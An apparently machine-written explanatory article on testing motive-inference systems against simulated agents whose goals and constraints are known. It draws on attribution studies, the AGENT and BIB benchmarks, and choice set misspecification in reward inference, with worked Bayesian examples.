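# Testing motive-inference systems on simulated agents with known goals and hidden constraints

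## Why motives are hard to check in people and easy to check in simulated agents

A motive-inference system is a program that takes a record of what an agent did and estimates what the agent wanted. Suppose the record shows someone leaving a party at eleven. They may have disliked the party, or they may have been enjoying it but had to catch the last train home at twenty past. The record is the same in both cases, so a program that sees only the departure can easily infer dislike when the person left because of the train.

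Such programs range from Bayesian models of how people read one another to large language models answering questions about a story. One reason AI researchers want good ones is that a machine acting on a person's behalf needs some account of what the person wants. The main technique for getting this from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The machine observes what people do and infers their reward, which is the number that a goal assigns to each outcome and that the agent tries to increase. If the machine mistakes a limit on what a person can do for something the person wants, it will pursue a goal the person never had.

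At least four things shape an action like a guest leaving early: reward, belief, constraints and skill in planning. The guest may believe the last train goes at 11:20 when it goes at midnight. Constraints are anything other than the agent's wants that limits what the agent can do, such as a wall, a closed shop, an option the agent never noticed or a binding rule. Planning skill matters because a guest who wanted to stay, and could have arranged a lift, may not have thought of it until too late. The observer sees only the behavior that these factors jointly produce, and a change in one can cancel the effect of a change in another.

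Nobody can look up a person's real motive afterwards. Asking a guest why they left a party early helps a little, but guests are polite, and people do not always know why they did something. People's constraints also aren't random. Someone who dislikes parties may choose an early train on purpose, so the dislike and the need to leave early occur together.

### Two experiments on reading other people

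Social psychologists studied this problem long before anyone wrote a program for it. In Jones and Harris (1967), *The Attribution of Attitudes*, 51 Duke University students read a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, which they were told was another student's answer in a political science exam. The essay either defended or attacked Castro, and the exam question printed with it either let the writer choose a side or assigned one. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for).

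Some readers might have missed the instruction or doubted the story, so Jones and Harris ran a second experiment with 97 students. The text was now the opening statement for a college debate, and the experimenter announced whether the team's advisor had assigned the side. Some of these students read a balanced statement. The averages for the rest appear below with those from the first experiment.

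| Condition | Pro-Castro text | Anti-Castro text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam essay, writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Exam essay, side assigned | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |
| Debate speech, writer chose the side | 57.67 | 22.89 | 34.78 |
| Debate speech, side assigned | 41.33 | 23.74 | 17.59 |

If readers had treated the assignment as a complete explanation, the gap in the assigned rows would have been close to zero. They made some allowance for the assignment, but about half of the gap remained in both experiments. Inattention does not explain this, because readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom of choice at 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Having readers first write an assigned essay of their own did not help either.

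Psychologists call this pattern correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error. It is the tendency to explain behavior by a person's character or wishes when the situation explains it. Researchers disagree about whether it is always an error, and Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* that it can be sound reasoning about situations that only partly compel people. Jones and Harris could not settle the question by checking the readers' estimates against the essay writer's true attitude, because they had invented the writer. They could only compare the estimates with what they thought a rational reader would conclude.

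In 1977, Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz got closer to a known answer by assigning roles at random. *The Correspondence Bias* (Russell, 1992), a master's thesis built around the same experiment, describes how they paired university students and made one the questioner and the other the contestant. The questioner wrote and asked ten hard general-knowledge questions, and contestants got about four right on average. Both students then rated each player's general knowledge against that of their peers. Contestants placed themselves well below average and their questioners well above it. In a second experiment, observers who had watched the quiz rated the contestants as average and the questioners as exceptional. The questioners rated both players as average.

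The constraint here comes from the roles. A questioner can ask about whatever they happen to know and never has to reveal a gap, while a contestant can hardly avoid revealing several. Because the roles were assigned at random, questioners as a group should know no more than contestants as a group. This provides a real standard of comparison, but only for averages. In any single pair the questioner may well know more, and an observer who thinks so may be right.

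Small changes to the quiz also change the result. In Russell's own version, with 100 students, the bias disappeared when the experimenter supplied the questions and the contestant answered six correctly. Ratings may not even reflect what observers think. Russell cites a 1984 essay study by Miller and colleagues in which readers drew the usual conclusions about writers who had no choice, yet 63% of those readers said the information was no use for judging the writer's views. They may have used the essay because an experimenter had handed it to them and asked for a rating.

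### Why more observation does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone does not reveal a person's motives, even to an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They divide the person into a reward R and a planner p, which represents all the skill, error and bias that turn a reward into behavior. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two; the proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. So a guest who leaves every party early may hate parties and plan well, or love parties and reliably pick the worst option. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, the reversed account (opposite reward, opposite planner) is about as simple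 as the original. Some absurd accounts, such as an agent that wants nothing and merely acts, are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that the account most people would find reasonable is more complex than these. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they plan, which they call normative assumptions, and cannot get them from behavior.

Not knowing an agent's constraints is a milder problem than not knowing how well it plans. An observer who suspects that a guest left early to catch the last train can wait for a night when trains run until morning and see whether the guest stays. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this kind of ambiguity disappears if the agent plans perfectly and is observed in a wide enough range of environments. If the quality of its planning is unknown, observing it in more environments may not help.

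A simulated agent's behavior comes from a program, a planner or a prompted language model, and the people who built the agent chose its reward and constraints. Those choices are the ground truth, so a designer can mark each inference right or wrong, which nobody could do for the students at Duke. But the theorem still applies to the system under test, because the behavior it receives still fits every reward under some planner. A system that finds the right reward does so because its assumptions about planning resemble the planner the designer installed. A good score is therefore evidence that the system reasons well when those assumptions hold, but not that people satisfy them.

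### The choice rule and Bayes' rule

The most common assumption of this kind is that agents are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often without always choosing the best. In symbols:

P(a | R, C) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ exp(β R(b)), with the sum running over every option b in C

Here a is the option the agent took, and R(a) is the reward it brings. C is the choice set, the options the agent could in fact have taken. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the best option. At β = 0 it picks at random, and when β is large it picks the best option nearly every time. P(a | R, C) is the probability that an agent with reward R and choice set C takes option a.

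To get from the action back to the reward, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | a, C) = P(a | R, C) P(R) / Σ P(a | S, C) P(S), with the sum running over every candidate reward S

P(R) is the prior, the probability the observer gave reward R before seeing anything, and P(R | a, C) is the probability afterwards. The denominator makes the results add up to one. Researchers call this procedure inverse planning because it works backwards from the observed actions to the goals that would have led a planner to take them.

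Some invented numbers for the party show how much the inference depends on the choice set C. Suppose 70% of guests enjoy such parties and 30% do not. A guest who enjoys the party gets reward 1 from staying late and 0 from leaving early, a guest who dislikes it gets the reverse, and β is 2. If both options are open, guests who dislike the party leave early 88% of the time and guests who enjoy it 12% of the time. An observer who sees a guest leave early should then raise the probability of dislike from 30% to 76%. If the last train rules out staying late, leaving early is the only option in C, so every guest does it with probability 1. The departure is then equally likely under either motive, and by Bayes' rule the probability of dislike stays at 30%. An observer who wrongly assumes both options were open overestimates that probability by 46 percentage points after a single departure.

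The mistaken observer becomes more confident with more evidence of the same kind, because each early departure multiplies the odds on dislike by about 7.4. After three nights with the same early train, the estimated probability of dislike is above 99%. Armstrong and Mindermann report a similar problem with planning errors. The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random noise, so a person who repeatedly makes the same mistake will look like someone who wants the result.

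An observer who does not know whether the train was a constraint can still reason correctly by assigning a probability to each choice set. If trains stop early on half of all nights, regardless of who is at the party, the answer after one departure is about 42%. The departure also raises the probability that the trains stopped early that night.

Many constraints influence people's choices without removing any options. With only two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which Walker and colleagues use to model whether a museum visitor puts money in a donation jar. They add a number for the visitor's disposition to one for the pressure of the situation, then convert the sum into a probability of giving. A disposition of 1 with no pressure yields a donation 73% of the time. A watchful museum guide adds 1.5, which raises the probability to 92%, the same as for a visitor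 with a disposition of 2.5 and no guide in the room. Someone who overlooks the guide will therefore estimate the first visitor's disposition as 2.5 instead of 1, and won't be able to detect the error from the donations.

### How to build a test bed

A test bed is a set of simulated agents and situations in which the designers know the right inference. The details vary, but building one usually takes five steps, which the party example can illustrate.

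1. Draw a reward. For each simulated guest, the program decides at random whether the guest enjoys parties, in fixed proportions such as the 70 and 30 above.
2. Impose a constraint. A second random draw decides whether the trains stop early. Keeping the two draws separate breaks the link that causes trouble with people, who partly choose their own constraints.
3. Generate the behavior. A planner takes the guest's reward and the options that remain, and produces an action, for example by the Boltzmann rule.
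4. Withhold something. The system under test might get the time of departure without the timetable, or the timetable without any word on whether the guest had read it.
5. Score the inference against the ground truth.

An agent's true reward can differ from the inference that the evidence supports. For example, a guest who dislikes parties may leave one to catch the last train. Leaving then gives no evidence of the dislike, so a system that answers "90% likely to dislike it" has reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Designers can address this by scoring the system over many guests or by comparing its answer with the one Bayes' rule gives for the same information.

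They can also measure regret, which is the reward lost by acting on a wrong inference, relative to a stated comparison such as acting on the inference made with the right choice set. Suppose a host decides whether to invite each departing guest again, and an invitation is worth 1 to a guest who enjoys parties and −1 to a guest who doesn't. On nights when the trains stop early, everyone leaves, so 70% of those leaving enjoyed themselves. A host who allows for the timetable keeps inviting them and gains an average of 0.4 per guest. A host who ignores it infers a 76% chance that each departing guest disliked the party, invites nobody back and gains nothing, so the regret is 0.4 per guest.

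A test bed also needs guests who were free to stay. Without them, a program could get a perfect score by attributing every departure to the train, even if it had not learned to tell the two kinds of guest apart.

### Three things that "hidden" can mean

Step four covers different tests, depending on who lacks the information. In the simplest case, the constraint is hidden from the observer, so the guest knows about the last train but the system does not. No system can tell from one departure which explanation is true, so the test is whether it stays suitably uncertain, answering something near 42% instead of 76%. The test becomes harder and more informative if the designer supplies several nights with different timetables, because the system then has enough information to work out that something other than taste is sending the guest home, and on which nights.

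A constraint can also be hidden from the agent. Suppose a guest leaves at eleven, unaware that a night bus runs past the door until three, while the observer has the bus timetable. If the observer counts the bus as one of the guest's options, leaving looks like a free choice and the estimate rises to 76%. But the guest never considered the bus, so it does not belong in the choice set and the estimate should stay at 30%. This case tests whether the system reasons from the agent's beliefs or from its own information. More facts about the world do not help here and can hurt, because the guest can seem to have rejected options that only the observer knows about.

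A constraint can be hidden in both of these senses at once. For example, a guest leaves to catch a train, and neither the guest nor the observer knows it has been cancelled. Twenty minutes later the guest comes back. A system has to explain the return by what the guest learned at the station, even though it looks as if the guest simply changed their mind.

In the third, looser sense of "hidden", the observer can see the constraint but tends to give it too little weight. The readers in the Castro experiments were in this position, and so is a language model whose prompt mentions the last train two sentences before asking how the guest felt about the party. No information is missing and nobody has a false belief, so a wrong answer suggests that the observer weighed the constraint badly. The designer can run the same story with and without the train and see how far the estimate moves. For the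 guest in the example, adding the train should lower it from 76% to 30%. A system that stays at 76% has ignored the train, and one that stops at about 53% has adjusted half as much as it should, roughly as the students at Duke would have done if the assignment had explained everything.

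## Agents that detour around an obstacle hidden from view

If someone crosses a room in a wide curve, an observer who can't see the floor will guess that something is in the way. The observer has to work out the constraint here, rather than the wish as in the party example, because the walker's destination makes the wish fairly plain. AGENT, a set of animated scenes that is one of the main test beds for this inference, takes the task from an experiment on one-year-olds.

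### Infants and the jumping ball

In the 1990s, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed infants a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a large circle. After the infants got used to this, the researchers removed the block. Nine- and twelve-month-olds then looked longer when the small circle repeated its jump with nothing in the way than when it went straight across, even though they hadn't seen it take the straight path before. Researchers treat longer looking as a sign that an event broke an infant's expectations. The difference disappeared in a control version where the block stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump had never served a purpose.

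Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, showed infants a ball jumping on its way to another ball while a screen covered the space it jumped over. They then removed the screen to reveal either an obstacle or empty space. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the empty space, but nine-month-olds did not. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that no law of physics requires an obstacle there, so only the ball's behavior could have led the infants to expect one.

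Csibra proposes that infants assume agents reach their goals efficiently, which lets them infer an action, a goal or the constraints of a situation from the other two. Infants can do this without thinking about the ball's beliefs or desires, and a program could pass a test modeled on the experiment without representing them either.

Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?* describes an experiment suggesting that infants expect an agent to take an easier route even when a shorter one is available. Twelve-month-olds saw a rectangle reach a circle through a gap in a wall, sometimes squeezing through with visible effort. When the researchers added a wider gap further away, the infants looked longer if the rectangle still squeezed through the near one.

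A second group had watched the rectangle squeeze through even though it could always have gone around the wall. These infants instead looked longer at the easy route. Gergely offers two explanations. The infants may have decided that this agent was disposed to squeeze or to take short cuts, or they may have assumed that something they hadn't noticed made squeezing sensible. The looking times don't show whether the infants attributed the squeezing to the agent's character or to a hidden constraint.

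### What happens in an AGENT trial

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, turned the hidden-obstacle experiment and three others into a benchmark of 8,400 short 3D animations. The other three scenarios cover preferences between objects, efficient paths, and the effort an agent will spend on something it likes. A program assigns each agent's preferences at random and moves it along hand-written routes, with rules for when to walk, jump or climb. The hidden-obstacle scenario, which Shu and colleagues call Unobserved Constraints, runs like this:

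1. The system watches an agent, such as a cone, travel to an object by a curved path. It either jumps or swings out sideways.
2. A screen hides the middle of the path. Enough remains visible to show that the agent left the straight line.
3. The test video repeats the journey, and the screen falls once the agent has arrived. In the "expected" version there is an obstacle that makes the detour efficient. In the "surprising" version there isn't.
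4. The system gives each version a surprise score.

In Type 3.1 trials, the surprising version reveals an empty floor. A system could pass these by treating any empty floor as odd, whatever the agent had done. Type 3.2 guards against this by revealing an obstacle in both versions. In the surprising one, the obstacle is a wall that does not justify the agent's path, because it has a doorway or is low enough to clear with less effort.

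Scoring depends only on the order of the two ratings. For a set of surprising and expected videos that follow the same familiarization,

accuracy = (1 / (N₊N₋)) Σ 1(rᵢ⁺ > rⱼ⁻), with the sum running over every pair of one surprising and one expected video

Here N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of surprising and expected videos, and rᵢ⁺ and rⱼ⁻ are their ratings. The term 1(...) equals 1 when the surprising video has the higher rating and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. A system that rates the surprising video 51 and the expected one 50 gets the same credit as one that rates them 90 and 10, so the score doesn't measure how strongly a system reacts.

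Shu and colleagues also tested 300 people, who rated videos from 0 to 100 and saw only one version of any scene. The surprising version always had the higher average rating. In the Unobserved Constraints trials, a single person's ratings were higher for the surprising version 92% of the time.

### A planner run backwards and a trained network

Shu and colleagues compared two systems. BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge, does inverse planning with the help of a physics engine, which is software that computes how objects move and collide. It rebuilds each scene in simplified form, with cubes for obstacles and spheres for the agent and objects. A planner then looks for the path with the highest utility, meaning reward minus cost:

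Γ̂ = the path that maximizes Σ r(g) δ(s(T), s(g)) − Σ C(s(t), s(t+1))

The first sum runs over the goal objects g and the second over the time steps t. The agent's reward for reaching object g is r(g), and δ is 1 if the agent's final position s(T) is at that object and 0 if not. C is the penalty for each step, a weighted sum of the forces needed to move the agent. A jump has a higher penalty than a walk, so the planner jumps only if the paths with lower penalties are blocked.

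BIPaCK then measures how well the observed path Γ fits this prediction:

P(Γ | S₀, Φ, Θ) = exp(−β D(Γ, Γ̂)), with β = 0.2

S₀ is the starting layout, Φ stands for physical quantities such as gravity and friction, and Θ for the agent's rewards and costs. D is the distance between the agent's path and the predicted one. β has a different meaning here than in the Boltzmann rule, because the probability of a path depends on how close it comes to the predicted path rather than on reward. A path at distance 5 is about 37% as likely as a perfect match, even if it is just as good for the agent. This can happen when the agent passes a wall on the left and the planner had predicted that it would pass on the right.

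BIPaCK uses Bayes' rule to estimate Φ and Θ from the training videos, then adjusts them based on the agent's behavior during familiarization. Its surprise score is the average distance between its predicted paths and the agent's actual path.

ToMnet-G extends ToMnet, a neural network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues published in 2018 for predicting what other agents will do. It has no planner or physics engine. It learns to compress an agent's earlier behavior into a list of numbers, which it combines with a new layout to predict the agent's path. Its surprise score is the gap between the predicted path and the actual one.

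The table gives accuracy on the Unobserved Constraints trials. Both systems received exact positions and shapes from the simulator, so these figures do not measure visual perception.

| | Type 3.1: empty floor | Type 3.2: obstacle that doesn't justify the path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .88 | .94 | .92 |
| BIPaCK, trained on everything | .93 | .88 | .90 |
| BIPaCK, trial type held out | .93 | .82 | .86 |
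| BIPaCK, whole scenario held out | .88 | .85 | .87 |
| ToMnet-G, trained on everything | .93 | .87 | .89 |
| ToMnet-G, trial type held out | .58 | .77 | .69 |
| ToMnet-G, whole scenario held out | .63 | .80 | .73 |

The two systems look equally good when Shu and colleagues train them on both of this scenario's trial types. When ToMnet-G is trained on only one type and tested on the other, it does little better than guessing on the empty floor. This is probably because every agent in this scenario takes a curved path, so its training includes no examples of an agent going straight. BIPaCK has less to learn because its designers built in the assumptions that walls block movement and that agents avoid unnecessary effort. Its scores stay steady, which shows that those assumptions suit AGENT's agents.

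ToMnet-G also relied on a shortcut in the preference trials, where an agent shows which of two objects it prefers and then chooses between them. It scored a perfect 1.0 on Types 1.2 and 1.4, where the test scene puts a harder obstacle in front of the less preferred object. It scored only .57 and .67 on Types 1.1 and 1.3, where the two objects are equally hard to reach. Shu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to predict movement away from the harder obstacle instead of inferring the agent's preference. This is the reverse of correspondence bias, since its predictions depended on the situation rather than the agent's preference.

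Held-out trials can expose a shortcut only if it fails on them, and this one still mostly worked when Shu and colleagues held out one type at a time. ToMnet-G scored .90 on Type 1.2 and .88 on Type 1.4, presumably because the type left in the training set contained the same clue.

### Whether the system has to infer anything unseen

The system gives its judgment after the screen has fallen and revealed whether there was a wall behind it. A score near .90 therefore doesn't show that the system can infer a hidden wall from the agent's jump.

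Shu and colleagues' data preparation makes the task easier still. They deleted the screen from the scene and filled in the missing stretch of path by fitting a smooth curve to the visible parts. BIPaCK and ToMnet-G then compared this completed path with the one they would predict for the test scene. Both versions of a trial share the same familiarization and the same journey, so their scores can differ only because of what the fallen screen reveals. BIPaCK therefore only has to judge whether a jump makes sense given the obstacle now in view, without inferring what might be behind the screen. AGENT's efficient-path trials, where nothing is hidden, require much the same judgment. This probably helps explain why BIPaCK's performance drops so little when it has never trained on the hidden-obstacle scenario. Passing shows that a system can connect detours with the obstacles that justify them,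 but not that it would have predicted an obstacle it couldn't see.

Csibra and colleagues also measured infants' looking after the reveal, so an infant might have found the jump pointless only on seeing the empty floor. The age difference is some evidence that infants had already inferred an obstacle. Nine-month-olds passed the version with a visible block but failed the one with a screen, so the screen must make the task harder for them. The reason might be that they have to infer the obstacle, or only that they have to remember the jump until the reveal. The programs have neither difficulty when they are given completed paths.

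A more direct test would have the system estimate the probability of a wall before the screen falls. Suppose half of all screens hide a wall, and an agent always jumps when there is a wall and 10% of the time when there isn't. By Bayes' rule, a jump raises the probability of a wall from 50% to 91%. If the agent enjoys jumping and does it half the time on a clear floor, a jump raises the probability only to 67%. A designer could compare the system's estimates with both figures to find out whether it uses information about the agent.

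AGENT's hidden-obstacle trials include no agents that jump simply because they like jumping. Every detour is supposed to have a practical reason, so an observer that attributed the jump to a liking for jumping would lose marks for being unsurprised when no obstacle was revealed. That observer would be wrong about AGENT's agents, but the path alone fits either explanation. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's point, and AGENT resolves the ambiguity by rewarding observers that assume agents are efficient.

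*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), a paper on video models and intuitive physics, argues that evaluations usually add up surprise over large areas or long stretches of time, which makes it hard to know whether a model reacted to the violation or to something else in the scene. AGENT's surprise scores also cover the whole path. The matched pairs reduce this problem for systems that receive exact positions, but a model working from raw video might react to how the revealed wall looks.

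### A favorite object behind a barrier

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark, built at about the same time, that comes closer to testing whether a system mistakes a constraint for a preference. Its scenes are grids seen from above, with simple shapes as agents and objects. In the inaccessible-goal task, an agent goes to the same one of two objects in eight trials in a row, then to the other in the test. In one version of the test, barriers now surround its favorite on all sides, and in the other both objects are within reach. A system should rate the switch as more surprising when the agent could still reach its favorite. The barriers are visible, so the task tests whether the system gives them enough weight.

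Three neural-network baselines scored between 74% and 82% on this task. That is better than guessing, but a system could reach 75% without tracking preferences. A program that accounts for barriers and picks at random between reachable objects would do so. When the favorite is sealed off, the program predicts the only object left and is always correct. When both are available, it predicts the wrong one half the time, so it scores that case as more surprising and gets the comparison right. The other half are ties, and a coin toss settles half of those correctly. The baselines may not have accounted even for the barriers. Gandhi and colleagues found that their video-prediction network often predicted that the agent would head for the sealed object, and none of the three baselines did better than chance when the test was simply which object an agent preferred.

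Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, reached 99.7% on the same task with an inverse-planning model. The model keeps running estimates of how likely each agent is to choose each object and of the agent's β, the reliability number in the Boltzmann rule. Before predicting a choice, it removes any object the agent cannot reach and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If it has learned that an agent picks the blue object 90% of the time and the red one 10%, and barriers surround the blue one, it predicts red with certainty. The agent's move to red is then unsurprising and gives no reason to think its preferences have changed.

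This is the right inference, but Tan and colleagues built the crucial step into their model. The model takes the barriers directly from the scene data and assumes that the agent knows which objects are out of reach. It shows that a system given the choice set can distinguish preferences from constraints, but not how a system would discover that an option was unavailable.

BIB also includes agents that take a roundabout path in familiarization when no barrier is in the way, which AGENT's hidden-obstacle trials lack. A system should stop predicting efficient paths for these agents, so it should rate another needless detour as less surprising than the same detour by an agent that had been efficient. The three baselines scored 73.8%, 56.5% and 50.1% on these comparisons. The Bayesian model scored 96.6%, because it estimates each agent's efficiency from what that agent has done. Neither benchmark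 puts such agents behind AGENT's screens, which would come closer to testing whether a system can tell habitual detours from detours around a hidden wall.

### Tests of multimodal models

Multimodal language models, which take images or video as well as text, appear to have no published results from 2025 or 2026 on AGENT or BIB. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) mentions later attempts at BIB with Bayesian models and with transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

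The closest recent test is in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang, Shu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates pairs of agents pushing circles around a walled space. The agents differ in size and strength, so one may be too large for a gap or too weak to move a circle. An observer has to pick each agent's goal from 36 possibilities and say whether the two are friendly, neutral or adversarial. The observer is not told how strong each agent is, even at the end, and so has to allow for a limit that stays hidden, which AGENT's trials do not require.

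People identified the right goal 78% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate, and its judgments matched people's less closely than those of SIMPLE, Ying and colleagues' inverse-planning model with a physics engine. The correlation with people's judgments of goals was .82 for SIMPLE and below .6 for every alternative. Google has released stronger models since Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025, so this result is weak evidence about what current models can do. The importance of constraints is clearer from a version of inverse planning without the physics, which found the right goal only 35% of the time even when the two agents had unrelated goals and did not interfere with each other. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the model not accounting for physical limits, such as whether an agent is strong enough to push a circle where it wants it.

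When two agents wanted the same circle in different places, SIMPLE identified the right goal in 59% of cases, compared with 76% for people. It often misclassified the conflict as an attempt by one agent to hinder the other. In one animation, a green agent takes the only circle from a red agent to move it to a different landmark. SIMPLE assigned much of its probability to the green agent trying to hinder the red one.

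## Choosers who could not take the better option

The scene data for Tan and colleagues' model listed every barrier, so the model could determine when an agent's favorite object was out of reach. Someone watching real people has no such list and has to guess which options they had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study what happens when a robot's assumption about those options is wrong.

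In one example, a shopper is buying peanuts. The store stocks an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller packet that holds more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that doesn't know this, and assumes the shopper saw both, will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

### The peanut purchase in numbers

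Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose the shopper either likes flash or wants value, and a motive-inference system gives each a prior probability of 0.50. The packet that suits the shopper's taste is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and β in the Boltzmann rule is 2. A shopper who sees both packets then buys the preferred one 88% of the time. A shopper who sees only the flashy packet buys it every time, whatever their taste.

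The table gives the probability that the shopper likes flashy packaging, according to three systems that make different assumptions about what the shopper saw. The last column gives the probability after five trips on which the shopper bought the flashy packet and overlooked the cheaper one.

| Assumption about the shopper | After one purchase | After five purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Saw both packets | 0.88 | over 0.9999 |
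| Saw only the flashy packet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even odds of either, and the same on every trip | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The even-odds system averages over the two possibilities. A shopper who likes flash buys the flashy packet with probability 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.94, and one who wants value does so with probability 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.56. Dividing 0.94 by the sum of these probabilities gives a 0.63 probability that the shopper likes flash.

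More purchases make the error worse for the system that assumes the shopper saw both packets, as with the party guest's early trains. It counts five purchases as five rejections of a packet the shopper never considered.

The even-odds system becomes slightly less sure of the shopper's taste because it can also learn about the constraint. A shopper who likes flash and sees both packets would still buy the dull one about one time in eight, so they would make five flashy purchases in a row only 53% of the time, while a shopper who never sees the dull packet would always do so. The five purchases therefore raise the probability of an oversight from 50% to 79%, and if the shopper did overlook the dull packet, the purchases don't show their taste.

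This reasoning assumes that a shopper who overlooks the cheaper packet once will keep overlooking it. If the shopper had an independent 50% chance of noticing it on each trip, buying the flashy packet five times would justify a probability of 0.93 that they like flashy packets. A system therefore needs an assumption about how long a constraint lasts as well as whether it exists.

### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

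Freedman and colleagues use the term "choice set misspecification" for cases where an observer is wrong about which options an agent had. They classify these errors by how the agent's real choice set overlaps with the one the observer assumes, and by whether the agent could have taken the option with the highest true reward across both sets.

| Class | What the observer assumes | Could the agent take the best option? |
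|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few options | Yes |
| A2 | Too many options | Yes |
| A3 | Some real options missing, some unavailable ones added | Yes |
| B2 | Too many options | No |
| B3 | Some real options missing, some unavailable ones added | No |

There is no B1, because an observer who only leaves options out cannot add one the agent lacked. Freedman and colleagues also exclude cases where the agent does something the observer thought impossible, because a robot could then detect its mistake and fall back on some safe behavior.

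A shopper who misses the cheaper packet belongs to class B2 if they want value, because the best option was unavailable to them, and to class A2 if they like flash. In the A2 case, the robot's false assumption moves its estimate in the right direction, from 0.50 to 0.88.

### The gridworld experiment

To measure the effect of each class, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating routes to a robot. They used four 20-by-20 gridworlds, which are maps divided into squares. Each map had a start in the upper-left corner, a goal in the lower-right and patches of lava. A route's reward depended on how much lava it crossed, whether it reached the goal and how many steps it took, up to a limit of 35. The robot was given the goal's value, 2, but had to infer the weights on lava and time.

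Each run went as follows:

1. The program drew two choice sets at random, one for the simulated person and one for the robot to assume. It drew them from a master list of routes, each of which was the best route under at least one possible reward.
2. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set.
3. The robot inferred the reward twice, once with the person's real choice set and once with the wrong one.
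4. The program planned a route for each inference and scored both routes by the true reward.

Regret here is the score lost by using the wrong choice set. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes brings the robot closer to the truth, as with the shopper who likes flash. Each class had 24 runs, one for each of six pairs of choice sets in each of four worlds.

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
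|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong choice set often made no difference to how well the robot did. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad runs. In the worst, the robot lost 24.7, more than ten times the value of reaching the goal. That run alone accounts for half of the class average. With only 24 runs, 2.059 is a poor estimate of the loss from a typical B3 error, but the experiment shows that such errors can cause far larger losses than the others.

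Freedman and colleagues also measured the robot's confidence using entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the possible rewards. They subtracted the entropy of the robot's belief under the wrong choice set from its entropy under the right one, so a positive result means the wrong set made the robot too confident. The average was +0.256 for A1 and −0.256 for A2, so assuming too many options tended to make the robot less confident than it should have been.

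That is the reverse of the peanut example, where adding the unseen packet made the system overconfident. Either error can occur, depending on which option the observer adds. Suppose a shopper chose between a flashy packet and a dull one, and the correct estimate is 0.88. If the system wrongly adds a second, equally attractive flashy packet, its estimate falls to 0.81. With that packet available, a shopper who likes flashy packets would have bought it instead about half the time, so buying the first one is weaker evidence of their taste.

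### How a robot can learn the opposite of the truth

A robot's inference is most wrong when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes they had. In one B3 example, the simulated person wants to avoid lava and finish quickly but has only two routes available, both bad, and chooses the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set omits the rejected route, and the other routes in it are all shorter and cross less lava. The robot therefore wrongly infers that the person likes lava and long journeys.

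In the matching B2 example, the robot also considers routes that the person could not take, but it knows about the one the person rejected. It correctly infers that the person prefers to avoid lava, because the chosen route avoided some. It still wrongly infers that the person likes long routes, because it considers shorter routes with the same amount of lava.

The difference is easy to calculate if the store also sells a gift tin of peanuts, which is even flashier than the flashy packet and even worse value. To a shopper who wants value, the dull packet is worth 1, the flashy packet 0 and the tin −1. A shopper who likes flash ranks them in the opposite order. Suppose a shopper notices the flashy packet and the tin, misses the dull packet, and buys the flashy packet.

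| Options the system assumes | Probability that the shopper likes flash |
|---|---|
| Flashy packet and tin (correct) | 0.12 |
| All three (B2 if the shopper wants value) | 0.50 |
| Flashy packet and dull packet (B3 if the shopper wants value) | 0.88 |

Turning down the tin is evidence that the shopper wants value. When a system includes all three options, the apparent rejection of the dull packet cancels this evidence, and the system's estimate of the motive doesn't change. If the system leaves out the tin, only the apparent rejection counts, so it gives the wrong motive the probability it should give the right one.

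Freedman and colleagues argue that this complete reversal cannot happen in B2 as long as the person had more than one option. The assumed set then contains everything the person rejected, so it must include something worse than what they chose. This argument doesn't cover their original shopper, who could see only the flashy packet and so had nothing worse to reject. The flashy packet is also the worse of the two that the robot considers. A person with only one option can therefore be misread just as badly in B2 as in B3.

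### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be the person's real options or the robot's assumption.

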